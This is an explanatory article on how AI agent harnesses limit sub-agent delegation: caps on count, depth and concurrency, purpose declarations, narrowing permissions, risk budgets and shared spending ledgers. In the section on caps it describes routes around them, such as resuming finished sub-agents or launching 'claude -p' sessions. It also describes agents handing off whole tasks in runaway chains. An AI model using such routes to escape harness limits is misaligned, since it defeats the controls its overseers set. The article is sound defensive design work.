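The model is better than a counter at judging whether a sub-agent is needed. A counter treats a useful thirteenth reviewer and a pointless one alike. It also lets each agent in a chain hand its whole task to the next until the depth limit stops the chain. On 7 July 2026, Anthropic reported making Claude Code's agents less likely to hand off their whole task in this way, which suggests that some had been doing so.

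### Current defaults

The table lists the default limits in three coding or general agent products and in OpenAI's API.

| | Per turn | Per parent | At the same time | Depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | None | 20 per session | 3 | None |
| Codex | None | None | 6 open threads per session | 1 | None |
| OpenAI Responses API (beta) | None | None | 3 in the whole tree | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
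| OpenClaw | None | 5 active | 8 per parent | 5 | None |

None of them has a true per-turn cap. Claude Code's concurrency cap comes closest. If no sub-agents are running and none finishes while the harness handles a turn, that turn can start at most 20. The next turn can start 20 more if the first 20 have finished.

OpenAI's API has the tightest concurrency cap. The cap counts sub-agents at every depth but not the first agent, and developers can raise it as high as they like. But the API doesn't limit depth or the total number of sub-agents, so running three at a time on five-minute tasks still allows 36 starts an hour for as long as the run continues.

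OpenClaw allows an agent five active sub-agents and eight running ones, so the limit of five applies first unless someone raises it.

The Codex figures come from OpenAI's documentation and may not hold for every session. Codex has a newer multi-agent system that takes its limit from a different setting and rejects the old setting. A review comment from May (GitHub, 2026) warned that a proposed change could apply the newer system's limit to a session using the older system. A user who relies on the limit of six should check which system the session uses.

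OpenAI first capped Codex at 12 sub-agents "in total", in the words of the code change, although the setting limits how many threads can be open at once. In January 2026, version 0.91.0 halved the cap to six to tighten "guardrails in agent fan-out behavior", according to NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.91.0*.

LangChain, a library for building agents, lets developers set their own limits on tool calls. A limit can apply to one tool, such as the one that starts sub-agents. It can cover a single run, which is everything the agent does for one user message, or a whole conversation. A run can contain many turns, so neither option is a per-turn cap.

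Claude Code users can add a missing cap with a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block it. A hook on the dispatch tool could keep a count in a file and block every call after the fiftieth. Hooks in the main settings file also run inside sub-agents, so a hook placed there would cover the whole tree of agents. The script would have to lock the file during each update, because parallel dispatches could otherwise read the same count before any of them changed it.

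### How Claude Code's limits changed in 2026

Within two months in the summer of 2026, Anthropic introduced nested delegation, added three new restrictions and then withdrew or relaxed two of them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 June | Sub-agents can start sub-agents, up to five levels deep | The depth limit prevents "runaway concurrent trees" |
| 17 July | At most 200 sub-agents per session | "to stop runaway delegation loops" |
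| 21 July | At most 20 sub-agents at once | One message can no longer start unlimited background agents |
| 21 July | Nesting off by default | None given |
| 24 July | Nesting on again, up to three levels | None given |
| 7 August | The limit of 200 per session removed | Long sessions no longer refuse new agents |

When nesting arrived in June, Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) mentioned only one new protection, a limit of five levels. That limit is weak if nothing restricts how many sub-agents each agent may start.

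On 1 July, Anthropic made sub-agents run in the background by default, so an orchestrator no longer had to wait between waves of them. Anthropic added the concurrency cap three weeks later.

The limit of 200 applied to the total number of sub-agents started, and it lasted three weeks. Users could change it, and the `/clear` command, which starts a fresh conversation, reset the count. The same release limited web searches to 200 per session to stop "runaway search loops".

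Its weakness was that a long, productive session could reach the same count as a runaway loop. A loop that keeps 20 slots busy with five-minute tasks could reach 200 in 50 minutes, while a session that starts ten useful sub-agents an hour would reach it in 20 hours. On the hard projects in LoopsBench, Claude Code started about 134 sub-agents per task, so a second project of that size in the same session would have hit the cap. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) presented the cap's removal as an improvement for long-running sessions and noted that the concurrency and depth limits still applied.

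Those two limits don't replace a total cap. Since 7 August, a loop that stays within 20 sub-agents at once and three levels of nesting can keep starting more until a spending limit, a usage allowance or a person stops it. The changelog doesn't include how many loops the cap had stopped or how many ordinary sessions it had interrupted, so outsiders can't tell whether removing it did more good than harm.

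A count that resets whenever the user sends a message might have worked better. A person who gives new instructions throughout the day would keep getting a new allowance, while an unattended loop would run out. Claude Code already has limits of this kind for other activities. An idle session working towards a goal can check on long-running background work three times, and the user's next message allows three more. In the desktop app, a session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user to type again. The allowance for sub-agents would have to be large enough for a single request that really needs 134 sub-agents.

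The changes to nesting were even quicker. In *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) listed the 21 July switch-off of nesting as a breaking change, meaning it can stop existing setups from working, and advised people with several layers of sub-agents to set the depth themselves. Three days later, a default depth of three made that unnecessary for most of them. If each agent starts five sub-agents, going from five levels to three lowers the maximum from 3,905 sub-agents to 155.

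OpenClaw, by contrast, has raised its default depth from one to five, the highest value the setting accepts. At the default fan-out, this raises the number of sub-agents that can be active at once from five to the 3,905 calculated earlier. If a user also raises the limit per agent to its maximum of 20, the settings allow almost 3.4 million, though the provider's rate limits would take effect long before that. Lowering the depth is the most effective way to limit the tree, because removing a layer also removes all the slots its agents would have had.

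### Agents that the caps miss

A cap covers only the ways of starting an agent that the harness actually checks. Anthropic lists several exceptions to Claude Code's limit of 20:

- Resuming a finished sub-agent takes a slot but skips the check. A session with 20 running sub-agents and 15 finished ones could therefore reach 35.
- A fork that the user starts with the `/subtask` command also takes a slot, and the limit never blocks it.
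- Sessions using "ultracode", one of Claude Code's effort settings, have no concurrency limit.
- Workflow agents and long-lived teammates follow limits of their own.

Resuming sub-agents matters most for runaway delegation because the model can do it without the user. An orchestrator that has reached the limit can't start a new reviewer, but it can send more work to one it has already started. Even a cap on the total would not prevent this if it counted only new sub-agents. Because teammates are exempt, the limit of 20 might not have applied to a run like rulestack's.

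Codex's first depth limit had a similar gap. It recorded depth only for sub-agents that an agent had started with the dispatch tool. A sub-agent that Codex created for its built-in review feature counted as depth zero, like the first agent, so the depth check would have let it start its own sub-agent. This was deliberate, since one of the tests in OpenAI's code change checks for this result.

An agent that can run commands may be able to start another agent without the dispatch tool. Claude Code, for example, can run from the command line with `claude -p`. A sub-agent at the depth limit has no dispatch tool, but if its permissions allow that command, it could open a separate session, presumably with its own counters. Developers who want to enforce the cap must also block such commands.

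The Linux limit on a group of processes offers some protection here, because it counts every process in the group, however it started. But it also counts compilers, test runners and other ordinary programs, so it has to be high enough to allow normal work. It would stop runaway growth in the number of command-line agents, but probably not the first few dozen.

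## Declaring a purpose for each dispatch and limiting what the sub-agent may do

A purpose declaration gives a harness more information than a count of dispatches does. Before starting a sub-agent, the dispatching agent must state why it is delegating, what the sub-agent should work on and return, when the sub-agent should stop, and which tools it needs.

A declaration has a separate field for each answer, so software can compare the fields with other dispatches and with what the sub-agent later does. An ordinary task message could hold much of the same information, but it is free text, which the harness usually passes on without examining.

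### A bad and a good declaration

The orchestrator in the payments review could fill in the same five fields in very different ways.

| Field | Bad declaration | Good declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for delegating | Help with the review | These three files handle refunds and don't depend on the other nine, so one agent can review them in parallel with the rest |
| Scope | The payments code | `refund.py`, `ledger.py` and `limits.py` |
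| Expected output | Any issues | For each file, missing permission checks and unsafe database queries with line numbers, or "none found" |
| Stopping condition | When finished | When every file has an entry, or after 20 turns |
| Permitted tools | All | Reading and searching files |

Four reviewers given the bad declaration could all read the same twelve files. The declaration doesn't specify whether the email service counts as payments code, and each reviewer has the tools to edit or deploy whatever it finds. With the good declaration, the scope field shows if two reviewers have been assigned the same file.

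Good declarations cost little to write. If each takes 300 tokens, all 24 for the nested review cost about $0.11 at the output price used earlier, compared with $4.37 for the review itself.

### What a harness can do with the fields

Rejecting empty fields is easy but achieves little, because a vague entry like "help with the review" would still pass. Checking for duplicates is more useful. If the scope field lists files, the harness can refuse to dispatch a second reviewer for the same files and name the reviewer already working on them.

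It can also compare a sub-agent's scope with its parent's, which would stop early the endless chain described in the *LCM* paper. The check should exempt the first agent, which may have a good reason to hand everything to a fresh context.

Two agents sometimes need the same scope. A verifier, for example, has to read the file that the reviewer read. When checking for duplicates, the harness should therefore compare expected outputs as well as scopes. Simple software will miss two declarations that describe the same job in different words, so a model or a person has to catch them.

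The harness can match the declared purpose to an agent type, which is a predefined set of instructions and tools. If the orchestrator requests a "code reviewer" and that type includes only read and search tools, the sub-agent can't edit files, whatever the task message contains.

A person could also approve each declaration, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many users approved without reading. Still, it suggests that a prompt for each of 24 dispatches would stop few of them.

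In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that auto mode was the product's default by August 2026. The classifier blocks actions that "escalate beyond the task scope", according to documentation quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

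*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party guide, adds that the classifier reads each sub-agent's task before the sub-agent starts and blocks dangerous tasks. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report before the orchestrator receives the report. These checks look for harm and for actions beyond the request, so a fifth sub-agent sent to review the same harmless files would probably pass both checks.

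Logged declarations help after something goes wrong. If a sub-agent deletes a table, for example, an investigator can follow the stated purposes up the tree to see where the deletion entered the task. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, keeps a log for each delegated task and a list of the goals in each batch. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, it starts deleting these records after seven days, so a company that wants to investigate older incidents has to copy them elsewhere.

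The harness can also compare the scope with the sub-agent's tool calls. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often leave files unread. If the scope lists three files and a log records which ones the sub-agent opened, ordinary software could detect an unopened file without relying on the sub-agent's report. It could also raise a warning when a sub-agent assigned to review refunds opens the email service. It couldn't detect whether the sub-agent examined an opened file carefully.

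Each field therefore has a part that software can enforce and a part that only informs the sub-agent or a reviewer.

| Field | What the harness can enforce | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for delegating | The field isn't empty | Whether the task needs another agent |
| Scope | Which files and systems the sub-agent can reach | Whether it needs all of them |
| Expected output | The format of the report | Whether the findings are correct |
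| Stopping condition | A limit on turns, tokens or time | Whether the work is good enough to stop |
| Permitted tools | Which tools the sub-agent has | How it uses them |

The reason is the only field that bears directly on whether to delegate, and it is also the one that software can enforce least.

### What current products require

In Claude Code, the orchestrator writes a task message and normally picks an agent type. If it omits the type, the harness uses a general-purpose sub-agent, and the call fails only if the session doesn't have one. The general-purpose type has every tool available to sub-agents, so the default is the least restricted type.

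Users can restrict sub-agents through definition files and settings. A definition file can list either the tools a type of sub-agent may use or those it may not, and a setting can block a whole type. A definition can also set a maximum number of turns, after which the sub-agent is forced to stop. However, the orchestrator can resume it, so the limit doesn't necessarily end the work.

Some of these restrictions apply only in certain cases. A user who runs the main session as a custom agent can list the types of sub-agent it may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's definition. A sub-agent's permission mode has no effect if the main session is in auto mode or accepts file edits automatically, though limits on the sub-agent's tools still apply.

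In one of Anthropic's examples, a research sub-agent has no editing tools but can still run shell commands. Those commands can also change files, so a reviewer that must not change anything also needs a sandbox, a permission rule or a hook. Another Anthropic example uses a hook to block database commands containing words such as `DELETE` or `UPDATE`.

Hermes has separate fields for the goal and its context. The Nous Research documentation gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad goal because the sub-agent has not seen any error. The good example includes the file, line, error message and likely cause.

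An optional field describes the expected format of the answer. If the sub-agent's answer doesn't match, Hermes gives the sub-agent one chance to correct it. If that fails, the orchestrator still receives the text, marked as unvalidated, so that an hour's work isn't lost over a formatting mistake.

Hermes also has a role field that helps determine whether a sub-agent may delegate. An "orchestrator" gets the dispatch tool, and a "leaf", the default, doesn't. But the default depth limit of one prevents sub-agents in either role from delegating until a user raises it. The parent model can't choose a sub-agent's tools. Each sub-agent inherits its parent's tools, except for a few such as those for sending messages and scheduling jobs. This keeps a sub-agent from gaining tools that its parent lacks, but it also means the parent can't give a reviewer fewer tools than usual.

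Neither product's documentation describes a required field for the orchestrator's reason for delegating. The orchestrator must give the sub-agent a task, but it doesn't have to explain why it isn't doing the task itself.

### What the evidence on briefs shows

The research system *SearchSwarm* has unusually detailed rules for briefs, the task messages that sub-agents receive. The main agent must write each brief as if to a new colleague. The brief should explain what to investigate, why the answer matters, what is already known, what remains uncertain and which leads have failed, and it should separate guesses from confirmed facts. Sub-agents must cite a source for every important conclusion and can't start other sub-agents. The main agent decides the direction of the research.

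The dispatch tool requires both a "prompt" and a "goal", but the sub-agent sees only the prompt. The harness uses the goal to label the sub-agent's report when it comes back, which can help the orchestrator keep track of its work.

The researchers tested their harness with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research problems. The model scored 47.7% without a dispatch tool, 50.0% with the tool and a bare description of its fields, and 57.7% with the full harness. The first gain is about five questions, which could easily be chance. The second is larger, but the full harness also encourages the model to delegate and requires citations, so the test doesn't show how much the briefs contributed.

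The full harness also considerably increased the number of dispatches. Writing a careful brief evidently didn't discourage the model from delegating when other instructions pushed it to. In runs with *SearchSwarm*'s own trained model, correct answers to BrowseComp questions mostly took three to five sub-agent calls, while wrong answers often took many more. The researchers attribute this to harder questions needing more searching. Even so, good briefs did not keep the model from delegating further on questions it would get wrong.

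Instructions can also have no effect. When the researchers gave the full harness to Tongyi DeepResearch, the model they later trained, it never called the dispatch tool.

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, offer a way to recognise bad delegation. Their benchmark uses a language model to judge how well an orchestrator divides work, assigns it and combines the results. The judge lowers the score for assignment when it finds any of these faults:

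- a vague role, such as "help me think" or "check this"
- helpers with overlapping responsibilities
- a task too broad for one helper to finish
- a model that doesn't suit the task
- a sub-agent that never receives a clear task

For a high score, each role must also be necessary, and the structure of the task must justify the number of helpers. A harness could use the same criteria at dispatch, but it would have to show the judge all the other sub-agents' tasks, because the judge can't detect overlap from a single declaration.

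The judge ranks runs reasonably well. Its delegation scores had a correlation of 0.77 with those of a human who scored 50 runs from each of the benchmark's eight tasks. But Gao and colleagues scored whole runs after they had ended, and a judge that does this well could still make many mistakes when deciding whether to allow a particular dispatch.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of purpose declarations on runaway delegation. Such a study would give the same model the same tasks, tools and caps, require a declaration in only half of the runs, and compare the number of dispatches, the amount of duplicated work and the share of tasks completed. It would also need tasks likely to lead to too much delegation, such as the vague request to make the payments service "ready for release". Until someone runs that test, the argument that declarations limit delegation is based on reasoning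 about how they work.

### A plausible purpose for any dispatch

Language models are good at producing convincing explanations, so an orchestrator can nearly always supply a reason for dispatching another sub-agent. In the release example, every finding was true, so an honest declaration for each job would pass every check on form, and the list of jobs would grow just as it did without declarations.

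By default, Hermes may start only two sub-agents in total when a user runs it for a single request with no later conversation. Nous Research says this is because, in benchmark runs of this kind, the agent used most of its dispatches to have its own work independently reviewed. Few reviewers would refuse a dispatch for that purpose. But each of these sub-agents had to load its instructions and read the repository again, and the developers decided that a numerical limit was the better solution.

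A declared purpose is harder to abuse if it also determines what the sub-agent can do. For example, if the orchestrator declares that it needs a reviewer for `refund.py`, the harness can grant the sub-agent read access to that file and nothing else. A false or careless declaration then gains the orchestrator very little. To deploy the code, it would have to declare a deployment, which the harness can refuse or refer to a person.

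This makes the declaration a request for permissions, so the harness no longer has to judge whether the stated reason is sincere. An orchestrator can still start 50 reviewers with read access, as long as it truthfully states a purpose for each.

### Authority that can only narrow

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) develops this idea into a complete set of rules. Software outside the model keeps a record of what each agent in a delegation chain may do and checks every action against that record. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it can reach (R), the types of action it can take (A), the classes of data it can handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform in one session (X).

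When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the parent's scope with the standard scope for the new agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition in either scope applies to it. Here is how this could work in the payments review.

| Agent | What its role allows | What it actually gets |
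|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read and edit the twelve files and the test database | The same |
| Reviewer | Read any source file and run tests | Read the twelve files |
| Verifier started by the reviewer | Read and edit any source file and the test database | Read the twelve files |

The verifier's role and the orchestrator both allow editing, but the verifier can't edit anything because the reviewer between them can't. An orchestrator without permission to deploy also can't start a deployment agent. Developers may therefore give the first agent very broad permissions so that every possible sub-agent can do its job, which makes the first agent's mistakes more serious.

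Six upper limits pass down the chain along with the scope: delegation depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Whoever sets up the session chooses these limits, and each handoff can keep or lower them but never raise them.

The ceiling on potential damage uses a score between 0 and 1 for each resource. In Muruaga's examples, a production database scores 0.88 and a shared team document 0.40. By default, the ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value at each handoff. If the developer's session starts at 1, the orchestrator gets 0.7, a reviewer 0.49 and a verifier 0.343. None of them can use the production database. The reviewer can use the shared document once, which leaves the reviewer with 0.09, and the verifier can't use it at all.

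Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from parent to sub-agent, provided that each sub-agent also inherits the amount its parent has already used. The proof covers one chain at a time, so it doesn't limit how many sub-agents a parent may start side by side. None of the six ceilings limits that number directly either, although the ceilings on depth and cost restrict the tree indirectly.

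The person or program that starts the session, rather than a model, also writes a purpose declaration that lists the objective, the permitted resources and actions, and anything strictly off limits. The harness can block an action outside this purpose or allow it with a warning. Because the declaration exists before any agent runs, an orchestrator can't invent a new purpose halfway through. But the declaration may omit something the work turns out to need.

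To test the rules, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 pairings of an attack with an office, banking, travel or messaging task. The rules blocked every attempt to send data or money out, whereas 75–100% of these attempts succeeded without them, depending on the type of task. Checking actions against the declared purpose reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and that of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

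Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used a type of action that the legitimate task also needed, such as creating a calendar entry. The rules cover only the type of action, not its details, so they allow harmful entries as well as useful ones. In another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action still succeeded.

The rules also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the harness denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval.

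These tests used single agents with tools. To test delegation, Muruaga ran 99 scripted chains of two to eight handoffs, and the software made the expected decision in all of them. A separate test confirmed that it blocks an agent beyond the depth ceiling. These results are good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but they don't show how real orchestrators behave under those rules or whether they delegate less.

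### Limiting actions instead of agents

Wang goes further and proposes letting agents start as many sub-agents as they find useful, while strictly limiting which of them may act. Wang argues that a sub-agent in a secure sandbox can't cause the harm in question, so a cap on sub-agents may block useful exploration without making anyone safer. For example, a broad search might produce a better fix for the payments service, and only the agent that deploys the fix puts the real service at risk.

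The method, Progressive Risk Vesting, starts with a definition of catastrophe and a maximum acceptable chance of one, δ, for the whole run. Control software called a governor then follows these steps:

1. Every agent starts in a sandbox and may create others there.
2. When an agent requests an action that could cause the catastrophe, the governor records exactly what it wants to do and applies any fixed rules.
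3. If the request passes, the governor sets an upper limit, a, on the chance that this action causes the catastrophe.
4. If a fits within what remains of δ, the governor subtracts it and allows the action once. Otherwise it refuses, or asks for a narrower request.

Each retry needs a new subtraction from δ, and a request must go through the governor even if a person has approved it. If δ is 5% and each deployment has a limit of 1%, the tree can make five deployments, however many agents helped prepare them.

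The guarantee holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their individual chances. If every limit is valid and all the limits add up to no more than δ, the chance of any catastrophe is at most δ. This is true for a tree of any size or depth, even if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Counting actions against the budget, rather than sub-agents, also leaves more room for exploration. If each sub-agent used up 1% when it started, a 5% budget would allow only five, including those that never ask to do anything risky. Wang simulated a choice between candidate solutions under these two rules. The best permitted number of candidates was five when each one used up budget at the start, and 14 when only the chosen one did. Average quality, after subtracting a small penalty per candidate, rose from 0.697 to 0.737. The result depends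 on the assumed penalties and on how well the parent can recognise a good candidate.

Wang also calculated the risk without such a budget, for agents that each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each authorized agent passes its authority to 0.6 others on average, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the tree is 1.2%. At an average of 1 it is 9.7%, and at 1.4 it is 51.9%. At 1.4, making each agent 500 times safer lowers the chance only to 51.1%.

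Both tests are synthetic, and Wang doesn't present them as estimates of safety in real systems. The guarantee also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The sandbox must prevent the harm, and the definition of catastrophe must cover what the company cares about. If reading customer data alone would be a catastrophe, reading it needs a charge too.

The most difficult condition is that the limit on each action must stay valid given everything that led to the request, including how the parent chose which branch to put forward. A monitoring model's score doesn't meet this condition by itself, and Wang doesn't show how to calculate a limit that does. For a deployment based on reports from 24 reviewers, the governor would have to allow for the chance that one of those reports is wrong. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether that chance is 1% or 3%, and at 3% the budget would cover only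 one deployment instead of five.

Even if every condition held, the method wouldn't prevent runaway delegation. Wang acknowledges that agents in a sandbox can still consume unlimited computing power and that systems need separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once. If all 3,905 sub-agents in the earlier tree were read-only reviewers, the tree might use none of the risk budget and still cost about $1,900.

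## Budgets shared by the whole tree, and how to stop it

A spending limit would stop that $1,900 tree at whatever sum the user chose, even though its reviewers can only read. The limit works only if it covers all the agents together and stops those already running when it is reached, and developers have got both parts wrong.

### One pot, not a copy each

Suppose the developer gives the payments review a budget of $5, and an orchestrator and 20 sub-agents carry it out. If the harness gives each of the 21 agents its own $5 limit, the tree can spend $105 without any agent exceeding its limit. If all 21 draw on the same $5, the tree can spend $5 plus the cost of any calls in progress when the money runs out.

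Microsoft made the copying mistake while building TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agent runs. In its test setup, a research agent passed its findings to a summarizer in a separate process, and the run had a budget of $2. Each process kept its own count, starting from zero, so the two agents could spend $4 in total. The setup passed every test because each agent's check was correct. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into one ledger that both agents read and update.

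Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the company's agent software, describes a budget that users can set in money, tokens or working time. Every sub-agent in the run draws on it. Users can also create named budgets for particular agents, and agents that list the same name share one budget, "not a copy each". An agent with several budgets must stay within all of them.

The budget lasts for a whole session and doesn't refill when the user sends another message. Working time is the total length of the agents' turns, so time the user spends reading doesn't count. If parallel sub-agents each add their own turns to that total, 20 of them would use up a 15-minute allowance in 45 seconds.

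Docker sets no budget by default, and its money limit doesn't count models that the software can't price. A model running on a company's own servers, for example, adds nothing to the total unless the user enters a price for it. Docker shows a warning if the price is missing, but a user who relies on such models should also set a token limit.

### Why a monthly cap acts too late

Many companies already cap what an account or team may spend in a month. Microsoft argues that such a cap can't stop a runaway run because the total arrives only after the run has finished, though a cap that updates every hour would stop a tree that ran for days. The overnight tree from earlier spends just over $900, so it would not reach a team's $10,000 cap on its own. If the team had already spent $9,500, the cap would stop the tree after another $500, but it would also cut off everyone else's work.

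The tools that enforce these caps usually count spending by API key, the credential a program uses to call a model. A run may use several keys or share a key with other runs. TokenOps instead attaches a run number to every call, including calls by sub-agents in other processes, and adds up the cost for each run.

Before each call, TokenOps compares the run's spending with its budget. At about 80%, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the limit on the response's length or stops the run. At the budget limit, it blocks every further call until a person resumes the run. Ordinary software makes all these decisions, so an agent can't persuade it to make an exception.

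In 27 test runs, TokenOps cut the average cost from $0.068 without controls to $0.014, and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The comparison of finished runs favours TokenOps by design, because an uncontrolled run that completed its task but went over the cap counted as a failure. Microsoft also doesn't separate the savings due to cheaper models from those due to stopping runs, and the system has no way to check whether an answer is right.

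### Setting money aside before spending it

A shared budget is open to the same race as a concurrency cap. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents sharing a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made a call that cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three calls went ahead in all 30 runs, and the sub-agents spent 69 units per run.

When the software locked the counter and reserved an estimated 31 units before each call, only one sub-agent could start, because two would have required reserving 62. This kept usage within the budget but left some of it needlessly unused, since two calls would actually have used 46 units.

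In a delegation tree, the harness can reserve money twice, once when a parent starts a sub-agent and again before each call to the model:

```
when parent P asks to start sub-agent C with a share s:
    lock the ledger
    if s <= 0 or s > left[P]   -> unlock and refuse
    subtract s from left[P]
    set left[C] to s
    unlock the ledger and start C

before C calls the model:
    worst = price of the prompt + price of the longest allowed response
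    lock the ledger
    if worst > left[C]         -> unlock and refuse
    subtract worst from left[C]
    unlock the ledger and make the call

after the response:  add (worst - actual cost) to left[C]
when C has ended and all its calls and sub-agents are settled:
    add left[C] to left[P] and set left[C] to 0
```

Each addition and subtraction after a call also has to happen under the lock. Every step moves money between the amounts left, reserved and spent, so these always add up to the original budget, however the sub-agents are arranged.

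The check that a share is positive matters because subtracting a negative share makes the parent's budget larger. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, also subtracts a sub-agent's share from its parent's budget, and version 0.0.3 accepted negative shares. The next version fixed this. *Concordat* also refuses to give a sub-agent an unlimited budget when its parent has a limited one.

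In the payments review, the orchestrator could give each of the four reviewers $1.10 and keep $0.60 for itself. A reviewer that finds two problems spends about $0.73, including the cost of two verifiers, and returns $0.37. Another that finds eight problems needs about $1.45, and the orchestrator can cover the extra $0.35 with the returned money.

With a shared budget, the busy reviewer would have spent more without waiting for others to return unspent money. But a reviewer stuck in a loop could also have spent the whole $5. Separate shares limit that loss to $1.10, though they can leave money where no agent can use it. In another version of Khan's test, the software split the 60 units into three shares of 20. Each call needed a reservation of 31, so no sub-agent could start. With a budget of 100, each share was 33 and all three sub-agents finished.

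A harness can also combine individual limits with a limit for the whole tree. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed software layer for running agents, counts each agent's resource use against that agent and all the agents above it in the tree. An agent then stops when it reaches its own limit or when the tree reaches the overall one. Linux limits nested groups of processes in the same way.

### A budget that the program can't copy

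The reservation works only if every programmer who edits the code remembers the lock and the subtraction. Khan's remedy uses the programming language Rust, which can restrict a value to one owner at a time. Code that hands over such a value can't use it again. Computer scientists call a type affine if a program may use each of its values at most once.

Khan's `Budget` type can be spent, split or merged, and each operation uses up the old budget and returns what replaces it. In simplified form:

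```
let (a, b) = budget.split(250, 250);
start_reviewer(a);
start_reviewer(b);
start_reviewer(budget);   // error: split has already used up this budget
```

The last line stops the program from compiling, so the developer finds the mistake before any agent runs. Khan wrote three versions of the faulty shared budget in Rust, and the compiler rejected all of them. If a program loses track of a `Budget`, the money in it goes unspent, so this mistake can't cause overspending.

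This remedy prevents one kind of programming error but doesn't make the limit stricter. A correctly locked Python counter also stayed within budget in all 30 runs, and for a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust version. Khan estimates that seven or eight in ten reports in the catalogue come from Python projects, which can't use the remedy without a rewrite. It also works only within one process, so it would not have prevented Microsoft's bug.

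### When a reply goes missing

Returning unused money is risky if the harness can't confirm it is unused. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example with a budget of two payments in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. The orchestrator allots one payment each to sub-agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the harness treats A as failed and returns its payment to the orchestrator. The orchestrator passes it to B, which makes a second payment. Then A's original request goes through. The agents have made three payments, although every allotment followed the rules.

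Their solution keeps an uncertain payment charged until the receiving system confirms whether it happened. A timeout alone never releases the money. *Agent libOS* treats calls with unclear outcomes similarly, charging the maximum reserved amount if it has no better measurement.

This can leave money locked up permanently, so a system with an unreliable network may run short of budget after spending little. Zhu and Wang accept that drawback for the sake of safety. They checked the rules with software that explores possible sequences of events and with two programs that they deliberately crashed, but not with real agents.

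For model calls, a wrong refund costs some tokens. For payments or customer emails, it can mean doing something twice that nobody can undo.

### How far a tree can overshoot

Many products only check the total after each call or turn, without reserving any of the budget beforehand. A tree can then overshoot its budget by up to the number of calls in progress multiplied by the cost of the most expensive one. For example, if 20 agents each have a $0.50 call in progress when a $5 budget runs out, the tree can overspend by $10, bringing the total to $15.

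At the prices used earlier, a $0.50 call means about 100,000 uncached input tokens and 13,000 output tokens. With caching, a payments reviewer's last turn costs only about $0.03, so 20 reviewers would overrun the limit by about $0.60. A developer who can't spend more than $5 could set the limit at $4.40. Docker likewise advises leaving some headroom, because its software checks the limit only between turns and doesn't interrupt a turn in progress.

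Khan compared existing limits on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, with spending capped at two cents. Five setups, including turn limits in three agent frameworks and two tools that track cost, each overshot the cap in all 30 runs. The cost trackers reacted one call too late. The turn limits didn't measure money, and in a related test, one let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. Khan's Rust version never overshot. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how the limits work, not how often they fail.

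A harness can avoid overshoot by refusing any call that might not fit. *BOSS* (2026), a method for getting better answers within a fixed token budget, makes a call only if

C + tok(p) + L ≤ B

Here C is what the run has used so far, tok(p) is the length of the prompt, L is the longest response allowed, and B is the budget. In a tree, C must also include everything reserved for calls still in progress.

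Reserving the maximum cost of each call sets aside more money than most calls need, because most responses are far shorter than the maximum. Allowing 32,000 output tokens at $15 per million means reserving $0.48 for a call that may cost $0.03. A $5 budget could then cover at most ten calls at a time, although it could pay for more than 150 at $0.03 each.

Estimating the length of the prompt adds to the problem. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting the tokens exactly brought the ratio close to 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. For some reasoning models, providers also bill for hidden tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, so even a strict check can fail. Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning for those models.

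### Agent Contracts and its four experiments

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) tested budgets together with several other limits. In its framework, each agent has a contract that sets out its input, output, skills, resources, time limit, success criteria and the conditions that end its work. An orchestrator can issue contracts to other agents, but their combined budgets can't exceed its own.

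Ye and Tan call this rule conservation. The orchestrator first holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected costs. It divides the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents request. When agents finish, their unused money goes into a common pool, so the amount available is

reserve + Σ (bⱼ − cⱼ)

where bⱼ is the budget of a finished agent and cⱼ is what it spent.

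All four experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller Flash-Lite.

| Experiment | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code, 70 problems | 50,000 tokens and three rounds, against no token limit and six rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
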